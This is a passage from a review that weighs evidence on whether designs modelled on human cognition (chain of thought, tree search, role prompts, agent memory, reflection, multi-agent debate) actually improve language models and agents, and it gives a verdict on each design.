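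The ARC-AGI-3 games allow a rough test of what the symbols contribute. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had language models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and plan inside it. With the same weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this method and 95.35% with it. The comparison is not matched, because the team replayed any game that scored below 80 with a higher level of reasoning and kept the better score, and because their method also gave the model a better memory of the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that better memory alone tripled GPT-5.6's score, when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

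About five weeks later GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on a different set of games. It had the same two memory aids and could not run code. A separate symbolic system evidently helped a weaker model but was not necessary for a stronger one. Marcus could answer that a network which invents an algebra and reasons with it is doing what he always said minds do, and his opponents could answer that it learned to do so from data, as they always said it would. The verdict on hybrid systems is "Not separated". Since September 2026, the evidence has weighed against the claim that reliable systems need symbols from outside the network.

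### What models still get wrong

By late 2026, models' remaining errors were no longer the kinds that the 2017 list would have predicted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them. Each belongs to a group of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. People working alone, without tools, got 90.8% right on the original versions of the questions, so the best models are more accurate than a typical person. The researchers picked questions that some earlier model had failed, so the models' scores understate their everyday performance.

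The models were less consistent than those figures suggest. When passing a group required answering all four variants correctly four times each, the five best models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. A forecast that "machines lack ability Y" implies that a model which fails one variant will usually fail the others, but Kelly's team found little of this. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four variants were unrelated, it would pass 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the groups, and it actually passed 80.5%. In most of the groups that the better models failed, they failed only one variant. Some failures persisted across models, however, and in one group 15 of the 18 models failed on the same picture.

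About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or path or by miscounting. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with other pictures. Eight models, given three attempts each, all failed 61.8% of its counting questions, compared with 16% of its questions overall. In Kelly's study, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, where models did best, and better on pictures, where models did worst.

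Extra reasoning does not fix the failures on visual questions. When Kelly's team cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistent success fell by only 3.1 points on visual questions, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions. Another 8% of wrong answers came from models that solved the familiar version of a riddle and missed the changed detail. Marcus has described this kind of failure for years, though it is now a small part of the total.

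Lake and colleagues named scene understanding among the tasks that people did better than machines. But none of the ingredients they proposed is about counting overlapping keys or following an arrow, and in 2016 they gave object recognition as an example of what generic networks already did well. Nobody has yet shown that a design borrowed from human vision fixes this visual weakness, but it is shrinking anyway. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, completed 30.5% of the visual groups without an error, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, completed 62.4%.

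## Prompts modelled on human thinking, 2022 to 2026

Least-to-most prompting succeeded on SCAN because researchers showed a language model, in its prompt, how to split long commands into short ones. Many other prompts also ask a model to work as a person supposedly does. These prompts are easier to test than most ideas borrowed from cognitive science, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the network.

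### Chain of thought and its controls

In 2022 people usually prompted a model with a few example questions and answers, followed by the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the steps behind each example answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the new prompt first explains that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, the model writes similar steps for the new question before it answers. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with the steps than without them.

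Wei and colleagues justify the method by asking readers to consider how they would solve a hard word problem themselves. This appeals to everyday experience, not to an experiment on people. But they also tested three simpler explanations:

- Perhaps the steps help only because they produce an equation. In this control the model wrote just the equation and then the answer.
- Perhaps any extra tokens help, because the model computes something for each token (a piece of text) that it writes. Here it wrote a row of dots, one for each character in the equation.
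- Perhaps the steps only bring relevant knowledge to the surface. Here it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA solved under each condition. SVAMP and MAWPS are sets of easier word problems.

| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |
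| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 |

Replacing the reasoning steps with dots, or putting them after the answer, brought almost no gain, so the steps have to be meaningful and come before the answer. They don't always have to be in words. Writing only the equation gave most of the gain on SVAMP and about half of it on MAWPS, where a model can often get the equation directly from the question.

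The wording of the examples also affected accuracy. When LaMDA had to track whether a coin was heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, it scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a chain of thought that worked, and a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

### Written steps as extra computation

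The dots were meant to rule out extra computation as the explanation, but they ruled out only extra work done in parallel. A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers. If it has 80 layers and answers at once, at most 80 layers can act in sequence before the answer begins. If it first writes 100 tokens, each one becomes input for the next, so up to 8,000 layers can act in sequence. Dots do not lengthen the sequence this way, because every dot is the same and so passes no result on to the next token.

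Theorists have shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Most theorists believe that tracking a ball through a long series of swaps among five cups is outside this class. A transformer can do it by writing down the ball's position after each swap. If it writes only dots before answering, it is still limited to TC⁰, unless the number of dots grows faster than any power of the input's length.

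Dots can still help with problems that split into independent parts. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a small transformer they trained from scratch. The task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The network reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It can use each dot to add up one pair of items, and a later layer can check whether a third item brings the sum to zero in every digit.

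The network learned to use the dots only when its training data also contained worked solutions made of independent sums. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which each step depended on the one before, as steps in human reasoning usually do. Ordinary text contains few examples of independent sums, which may be why the commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from dots.

Larger models now gain a little from filler text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on adding two remembered facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler had to come between the question and the answer. These gains are much smaller than those from written reasoning on mathematics.

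Other evidence suggests that models do use the steps they write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) reports tests on multi-step arithmetic with probes, small classifiers that estimate a value from a network's internal activity. A probe could usually detect each intermediate result only a few tokens before the model wrote it. The models were therefore working the problem out as they wrote, rather than explaining an answer they had already reached.

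### Where chain of thought helps

If written steps help mainly by holding intermediate results, they should matter most for calculation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of accuracy with and without chain of thought from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. The researchers do not count this 0.7-point difference as a gain, because chain of thought uses more computation.

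Their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They also tested planning a solution separately from carrying it out, and found that chain of thought mostly improved the second step. Models did better still when they wrote a formal plan for an ordinary program to solve.

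People also use pen and paper when a calculation is too long to hold in memory, so this fits a human analogy, though a narrower one than "thinking step by step". Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models the same word analogies, and misleading similarities in meaning hurt both groups' performance. They say it is unclear whether people and models benefit from step-by-step thinking for similar reasons.

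The verdict on chain of thought is "Not separated". The written steps cause the gain, but each one is both a piece of human-like reasoning and an extra round of serial computation, and none of these controls separates the two. The pattern of results across tasks better fits the computational explanation. The claim about human thinking rests more on introspection than on psychology.

### Why the measured benefit shrank

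Reasoning models such as o3 reason at length without being asked, so telling them to think step by step should add little. In June 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this with graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about three points from the instruction, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three. Answers took 20% to 80% longer with the instruction.

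Worked examples can even lower a model's accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral, which was tuned for mathematics, solved 83.8% of the problems given only the question, 86.1% with "Let's think step by step", and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 solved 67.3%, 81.4% and at most 80.3% under the same three conditions. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a capable model by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. Developers still often report scores obtained with such examples, which makes new methods look better than they are when compared with those scores.

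The gains are also shrinking because many models reason even when asked for the answer alone. Researchers use these answers as the baseline for measuring what chain of thought adds. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that only four of 20 published comparisons had prevented models from reasoning in the baseline. They compared the usual baseline with a forced one, in which they wrote the beginning of the answer for the model and cut off its output after 16 tokens.

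With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain of thought on competition mathematics over the usual baseline, which asks for only the final answer, and 16.0 points over a baseline that forces the model to answer directly. Under the usual baseline, it still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions. Across 29 open models, switching baselines changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. Telling strong models to reason therefore helps much less than it once did, though reasoning itself still helps them.

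### Voting and tree search

A model that reasons in steps can make a mistake at any of them. To address this, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) to take a majority vote over the final answers of many chains of thought. They point out that people, too, approach a hard problem in different ways. But engineers had long combined the outputs of several models by voting, so the verdict is "Named afterwards". Self-consistency has since become the baseline for other prompting methods.

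*Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, starts from the distinction the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It compares a model's choice of one token after another to System 1 and adds a planning procedure to serve as System 2. The procedure comes from Newell and Simon's description of human problem solving as a search through a tree of possible steps.

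Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each once. The method works like this:

1. The model proposes several first moves. One is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Another is 10 × 13 = 130, which leaves 4, 9 and 130.
2. The model rates each remaining set as sure, maybe or impossible to turn into 24. It should rate 4, 9 and 130 as impossible.
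3. The program drops the worst sets, and the model proposes next moves for the others. From 6, 9 and 13 it can play 13 − 9 = 4, and then 6 × 4 = 24.

OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 74% of a set of hard games this way, compared with 4% using chain of thought and 9% using a vote over 100 chains. The game suits the method unusually well because it has at most 36 first moves, 18 second moves and 6 last moves. An ordinary program can try all 3,888 sequences almost instantly.

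*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods at equal budgets of up to 20 calls to the model or 10,000 tokens read and written per question. On three sets of mathematics questions and one of commonsense questions, the plain vote regularly beat more elaborate strategies, including debate between several models. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the methods were closer, and voting combined with a prompt that made the model plan first beat the plain vote.

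Tree of Thoughts did better than the others in this test. With GPT-4 it beat the vote on the Game of 24 by a wide margin, even at equal budgets, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it did considerably worse. Wang and colleagues found that models were often poor judges of their own work, and a search that relies on inaccurate ratings will drop good branches. One puzzle and two models are too little to show whether deliberate planning helps in general, so Tree of Thoughts is rated "Not separated". The claim rests on psychology, although Newell and Simon's theory of search was as much a part of early AI.

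### Roles and emotional appeals

Many guides advise users to give the model a role, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer", as if the role gave it an expert's knowledge. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement on average. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy, but their methods for choosing one in advance were often no better than picking at random. Penn Today reports that a later Wharton study found no benefit from expert roles on most models, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all recommend them. A role may still usefully change the tone of an answer, which these studies did not measure.

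Emotional prompts have a firmer basis in psychology than role prompts. In 2023 Cheng Li and colleagues wrote eleven sentences based on theories of motivation, such as "This is very important to my career". Adding them to a plain prompt raised scores by 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another. In 2025 the Wharton group tried threats and offers of money on newer models with hard exam questions and found no significant overall effect, though accuracy on some questions rose or fell a lot. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues had already shown in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025) that small changes in wording or scoring can produce very different results from the same model. The verdict on both role prompts and emotional appeals is "No lasting gain".

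### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Psychology has done better at predicting where chain of thought fails. People do worse on some experimental tasks when they think in words. For example, they are less likely to recognise a face after describing it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six such tasks and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first. They expected reasoning to harm a model's performance only if verbal thinking makes people worse at the task and whatever limits people also limits the model.

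| Task | Harm expected in models? | Result with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether strings of letters fit a hidden grammar | Yes | GPT-4o fell from 94.0% to 62.5% |
| Pick out a face seen before | Yes | All six models fell, five of them significantly; GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | Yes | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
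| Spot a contradiction after trying to explain it away | No | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set; Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
| Judge how much water makes two tilted cups spill at the same angle | No | No significant change in five models |
| Choose the best of four apartments from many facts | No | Two models improved, GPT-4o was mixed, and Llama 3.1 fell because it often gave no answer |

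The vehicle task shows how reasoning can reduce accuracy. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's colour identified it exactly. People who try to explain the labels look for a general rule and get the exceptions wrong. GPT-4o did the same when it reasoned, although the correct answers were already in its prompt. When it answered directly, it usually got every label right by the second or third pass.

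The simple forecast that whatever hurts people will hurt models was right on three of six tasks. Adding the second condition makes the forecast fit the results much better, but Liu and colleagues applied that condition partly knowing the results. One reason they give for expecting no harm on the contradiction task is that most models scored near chance without reasoning, which nobody could know before running the test. In the 2025 conference version, they call the effects on the last three tasks mixed.

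The three successful predictions are still good evidence for psychology, because extra computation, the usual rival explanation in this field, cannot account for a model doing worse when it computes more. On the grammar task, GPT-4o scored only 64.6% even with a tree-of-thoughts search. None of the five verdicts applies, because the prediction is about tasks and not a design.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the forecast to implicit bias, on the idea that tests of this bias may measure the kind of automatic learning that the grammar task uses. If reasoning disrupts that learning, it should also weaken the bias. Reasoning reduced the bias by up to 91% in some settings, but further experiments showed important limits to this explanation.

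### Two systems after reinforcement learning

The comparison between language models and Kahneman's two systems was loose from the start. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes tests with trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. ChatGPT models solved most of them even when told to give the shortest possible answer, so their "fast" mode mostly avoided the errors that these tests associate with System 1.

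In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without showing it human examples of reasoning. The prompt still included one human idea, an instruction to reason before answering. The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for following a set format. During training its answers grew longer, it began to recheck its work, and its accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek-R1, the version the company released for general use, was also trained on some worked examples.

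Yao and colleagues had built System 2 as a separate procedure around the model. In R1-Zero, a single network produced the whole solution one token at a time, and it wrote at length because longer solutions earned more reward. The two-systems account of such models is therefore classed as "Named afterwards". *Thinker* (2025) describes an attempt to restore the division in training, with a quick answer, a check, a slow revision and a summary. Removing the summary lowered the accuracy of a small model's quick answers from 26.75% to 24.84%, while its slow revisions still reached 27.84%. This comparison tests the effect of the summary, but not the effect of dividing fast from slow thinking.

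Extended reasoning does not always improve a model's answers. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that it helped models work out what a speaker meant but hurt them on some trick questions where their first answer was right. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning made one Qwen model worse at recognising palindromes. Kahneman described System 2 as lazy because people avoid mental effort when they can, but reasoning models tend to reason too much. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote answers tens or hundreds of times longer than necessary for trivial problems, or kept reasoning after being given the correct answer.

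## Agents built with human-like memory, reflection and debate, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, developers increasingly put language models inside programs, called agents, that work for hours or days. An agent describes the situation to the model, reads the action the model writes, carries it out with a tool such as a web search or a file editor, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so anything the agent needs later has to be in the prompt or in stored notes. Developers must decide what to store, when to revise it and whether several models should work together. Many based these decisions on descriptions of the human mind.

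### Soar with a language model inside

Cognitive architectures are programs that model the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task. The two best known are Soar, which Allen Newell and his students began in the 1980s, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. Researchers mainly use ACT-R to model human behaviour and Soar to build general agents (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). Both run on if-then rules, such as "if the room is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn it on".

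Soar holds the current situation in working memory. Its three long-term stores are procedural memory for rules, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for past events. In each cycle, the rules that fit the situation propose actions, other rules rank the proposals, and Soar carries out the best one.

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed CoALA, a way of organising language-model agents based on cognitive architectures such as Soar. They argue that a language model resembles a system of rules, because a rule turns one string of text into a longer one and a language model gives a probability to each possible continuation. CoALA therefore keeps Soar's memory stores and its cycle of proposing, evaluating and acting, but replaces its hand-written rules with a language model.

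CoALA leaves out some of the most distinctive parts of Soar and ACT-R. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) notes that CoALA has no formal version of chunking, Soar's method of turning a solved subproblem into a new rule, and no counterpart to ACT-R's activation formulas, which calculate how easily a memory comes to mind from how often and how recently the person used it. Psychologists used those parts to predict how fast people improve with practice and how long they take to remember something. Without them, CoALA describes how to arrange an agent's parts but makes no such predictions.

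Sumers and colleagues used CoALA to sort existing agents and did not test it against another design. Three of the five agents in their table had no long-term memory. The verdict is "Named afterwards", and the comparison is based on psychology. CoALA may still have helped developers by giving them shared terms.

### A town of characters with memories

Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University built the best-known agents of this kind. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT. The program records everything that a character perceives as a list of sentences with times attached. The list soon becomes too long for the prompt, so the program scores every memory and includes only the best. The score adds three numbers:

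- Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour in the game since the character last used the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the event happens. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

The program first rescales the numbers in the list so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The table shows an invented example of a student deciding what to revise for a chemistry test.

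| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Stretched values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate breakfast, 1 hour ago | 0.995 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Broke up with partner, 20 hours ago | 0.905 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.33 + 1 + 0 | 1.33 |
| Lecturer hinted at a topic, 30 hours ago | 0.860 | 6 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.63 + 1 | 1.63 |

The hint ranks first, as it should, but stretching has a large effect on recency. The hint has lost only 14% of its recency, yet its recency score is 0 because it is the oldest memory on the list.

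The characters also reflect. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program asks the model what questions the last 100 memories could answer. It then stores the model's conclusions as new memories. One character, Klaus, often passed a neighbour in his dormitory but had never talked to him much. Asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named this neighbour without reflection and a fellow researcher with it. The characters also plan each day in outline and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1.

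To test these parts, Park and colleagues asked characters questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. They turned the rankings into ratings with a method from online gaming, where a higher rating means more wins.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Answers written by paid online workers | 22.95 |
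| Without reflection, planning or observations | 21.21 |

Each part of the agents' design helped, and the simple record of observations helped most. Park and colleagues reported a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions. Those standard deviations measure uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so the gap does not show that readers saw an enormous difference.

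The experiment compared the system only with weaker versions of itself and with the paid workers. It had no matched baseline, such as a character that searches the same record by relevance alone and uses the calls reflection would have needed for something else. It also did not test the recency and importance scores separately. Believability is a loose measure, since a character can be convincing and wrong. One claimed that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. The verdict is "Not separated".

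### Memory systems against the whole text

In 2023 a record of two simulated days was too long to fit in the prompt. Context windows, the amount of text a model can read at once, have since grown a great deal, so giving the model the whole record is now possible as a simple baseline.

Mem0 is a commercial memory system that extracts facts from conversations and updates them as they change. Its 2025 paper opens with the role of memory in human intelligence. Its developers tested it on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Mem0 got 66.9% right and a version that stores facts as a network got 68.4%, but a model that read the whole conversation got 72.9%. Mem0's advantage was that it read about 1,800 tokens per question instead of 26,000. Later that year Letta, a competitor with a commercial interest in the result, reported 74.0% for an agent that kept the conversations in ordinary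 files and searched them.

In November 2025, Salesforce researchers testing other people's systems found a larger gap. On their hardest questions about up to 150 conversations, models that read every conversation were 70% to 82% accurate, compared with 30% to 45% for Mem0. The researchers expected reading everything to become too slow and expensive for longer histories. For conversations that fit into the prompt, the verdict on human-like memory systems is "No lasting gain" in accuracy.

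HippoRAG has a more specific source in neuroscience. According to a theory from the 1980s, the cortex stores the content of a memory, and the hippocampus stores an index of the links between its parts. HippoRAG, which researchers at Ohio State University published in 2024, uses a language model to extract facts from documents and joins them into a network of names. For example, someone might ask which novelist was born in the city where the Inn meets the Danube. One document places that meeting point in Passau, and another lists Passau as a novelist's birthplace. An ordinary search may miss the second document because it mentions neither river. HippoRAG starts from the names in the question and spreads a score along the links until it reaches both documents, using a version of PageRank, which Google developed for ranking web pages.

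On one set of such questions, HippoRAG found 89% of the needed documents among its top five, compared with 68% for a standard search model. On two other sets it was about level with that model. In the same group's 2025 follow-up paper, a newer and much larger search model with no network gave better answers on average across seven datasets, though HippoRAG stayed ahead on the set where it had done best. HippoRAG 2, which added the newer search model and an extra filtering step by a language model, beat the search model alone by about three points. The network clearly helps with some linked questions, but these comparisons do not show whether the gain comes from the idea of a hippocampal index or from general link-following and extra model calls, so the verdict is "Not separated".

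### Reflection without feedback

People often find mistakes when they check their answers, so developers had models review their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, tested this without outside feedback. When GPT-3.5 looked for problems in its answers and answered again, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 75.1%, and to 74.7% after a second review. On a set of commonsense questions, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3% when the researchers stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. Earlier papers had reported gains from this method, but it requires knowing the correct answers in advance, which makes the model unnecessary.

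Reflection works better when the agent gets real feedback. Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues, has a model write a program, run tests on it, write a note on what went wrong and try again. The plain model solved 60% of 50 hard programming problems. Adding tests without notes left the score at 60%, adding notes without tests lowered it to 52% because the model was guessing at what went wrong, and adding both raised it to 68%. With only 50 problems, the eight-point gain amounts to four programs.

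Prompting a model to correct itself without outside feedback has produced no lasting gain. The claim that it would help rests on everyday introspection. This finding does not apply to reasoning models such as R1-Zero, which learned to recheck their work during training.

### Debate and the Society of Mind

In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. Yilun Du and colleagues cite the book as an inspiration for debate between language models in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In their tests, debate among several copies of a model beat single-model baselines on six tasks, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 85%.

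Debate has little in common with Minsky's theory, in which the agents are simple and specialised, because the debaters are complete copies of the same capable model. Even so, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists ReConcile, a "round table" of different models, as another method motivated by Minsky's book.

Huang and colleagues compared debate with a vote among the same number of separate answers. A single answer from the model was right 76.7% of the time on GSM8K.

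| Answers generated per question | Debate among three copies | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate looks slightly better than voting when each uses three agents, but clearly worse when each generates the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate helps by providing several answers to choose from, not by correcting mistakes.

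Later tests had mostly similar results. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat voting and similar methods. But one debate method improved a good deal when they changed how strongly its prompt told the debaters to agree, and it then beat the other methods on medical questions. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks, using similar numbers of model calls. The debate methods often failed to beat voting or a single model reasoning step by step.

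More favourable results tend to come from comparisons with weaker baselines. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that Du's method beat a single model on most datasets, but the single model answered only once. In the same benchmark, cooperative debate did better than debate between opponents, so an analogy with courtroom lawyers would have been a poor guide to design.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate between copies of a model with having each copy revise its own answer alone, to separate the effect of exchanging answers from that of extra thinking time. In one test, a small reasoning model got 85% of questions right by itself and 90% after a debate, which used 14.6 times as many tokens. But the share of questions that at least one copy got right fell from 93% to 91% during the debate, and rose from 93% to 94% when the copies revised alone. Some copies had evidently persuaded others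 to abandon correct answers.

The verdict on debate between copies of one model is "Explained by something simpler". Debate between different models is more promising. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing models helps, as did *ReConcile*. But combining different models usually helps even if they only vote, so debate should be compared with a vote among the same mix of models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most had settled on the same debate arrangement "by convention rather than systematic comparison".

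### When several agents win

People also form teams to divide work, which debate does not do. An argument from information theory suggests that dividing work has a cost. If C is everything known about a task, M is one agent's message about it and Y is the correct answer, then M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that one agent should do at least as well as several if it spends the same number of reasoning tokens and makes perfect use of what it reads. In their tests on questions that combine several facts, a single agent matched or beat the teams. Real models do not use long texts perfectly, so by their argument, teams could catch up when a single agent starts to lose track of what it has read.

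Kim, Gu and colleagues, including Yilun Du, looked for those cases in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others they talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The table shows the average success rate on five of the six benchmarks.

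| Task | One agent | Team without communication | Best team with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% |

Using a team of agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and team structures. Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, a single agent made a wall in three moves, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

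Even in finance, agents working in parallel without communicating achieved about 70% of the gain. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. Some of the finance gain may therefore come from extra computation.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, with a second model playing the customer. They registered their plan in advance and limited the tokens each team could write, based on what a single agent had used. In 13 valid comparisons, the team did worse than the single agent 12 times and tied once. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team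 scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

Yang and Shi tested only one kind of team, in which the planning agent never saw the full tool descriptions. About three quarters of that agent's orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. The result is strong evidence against that team but weaker evidence against teams in general. The verdict on teams that divide work is "Not separated". These teams do better on tasks that split into independent parts, but nobody has measured how much of that gain would remain at equal cost.

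### Testing an architecture from the inside

VeriTrace is a 2026 system that researches a question on the web and writes a report. A careful ablation of the system did not settle where its gain comes from. In *VeriTrace*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) describe a network of concepts and open questions that the agent updates in three ways. It sorts each finding by whether it confirms, contradicts or adds to what the agent already has, which they connect with metacognition, people's awareness of their own thinking. It compares each search result with what it predicted, as in theories of the brain as a predictor. It rebuilds the network when the evidence no longer fits, following Jean Piaget's account of how children revise their ideas. The researchers call these theories "design vocabulary" and do not claim that the system works like a mind.

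Zhao and colleagues ran three rival systems with the same language model. On a scale where 50 means as good as an expert's report, VeriTrace scored 52.60, the best rival 50.77, and an agent that keeps its notes in ordinary files 48.03. The researchers then removed parts of VeriTrace.

| Part removed | Change in score | Searches, compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with expectations | −1.96 | 1.22 times |
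| Sorting of findings | −1.83 | 0.41 times |
| Rebuilding of the network | −1.36 | 0.98 times |
| Links between concepts | −1.20 | 1.14 times |
| All four | −2.81 | 0.54 times |

Every part seems to matter, but the four separate losses add up to 6.35 points, and removing all the parts at once lowers the score by only 2.81. The parts therefore partly substitute for one another. Without sorting, the agent also ran fewer than half as many searches, so part of the drop in its score may come from having read less. No version replaced a part with an ordinary alternative that uses similar computation, such as a second check of each source. The choice of language model mattered more than any of these parts. The agent that keeps notes in files scored 53.94 with a stronger model, almost six points more than in the matched test. The verdict on VeriTrace is "Not separated".

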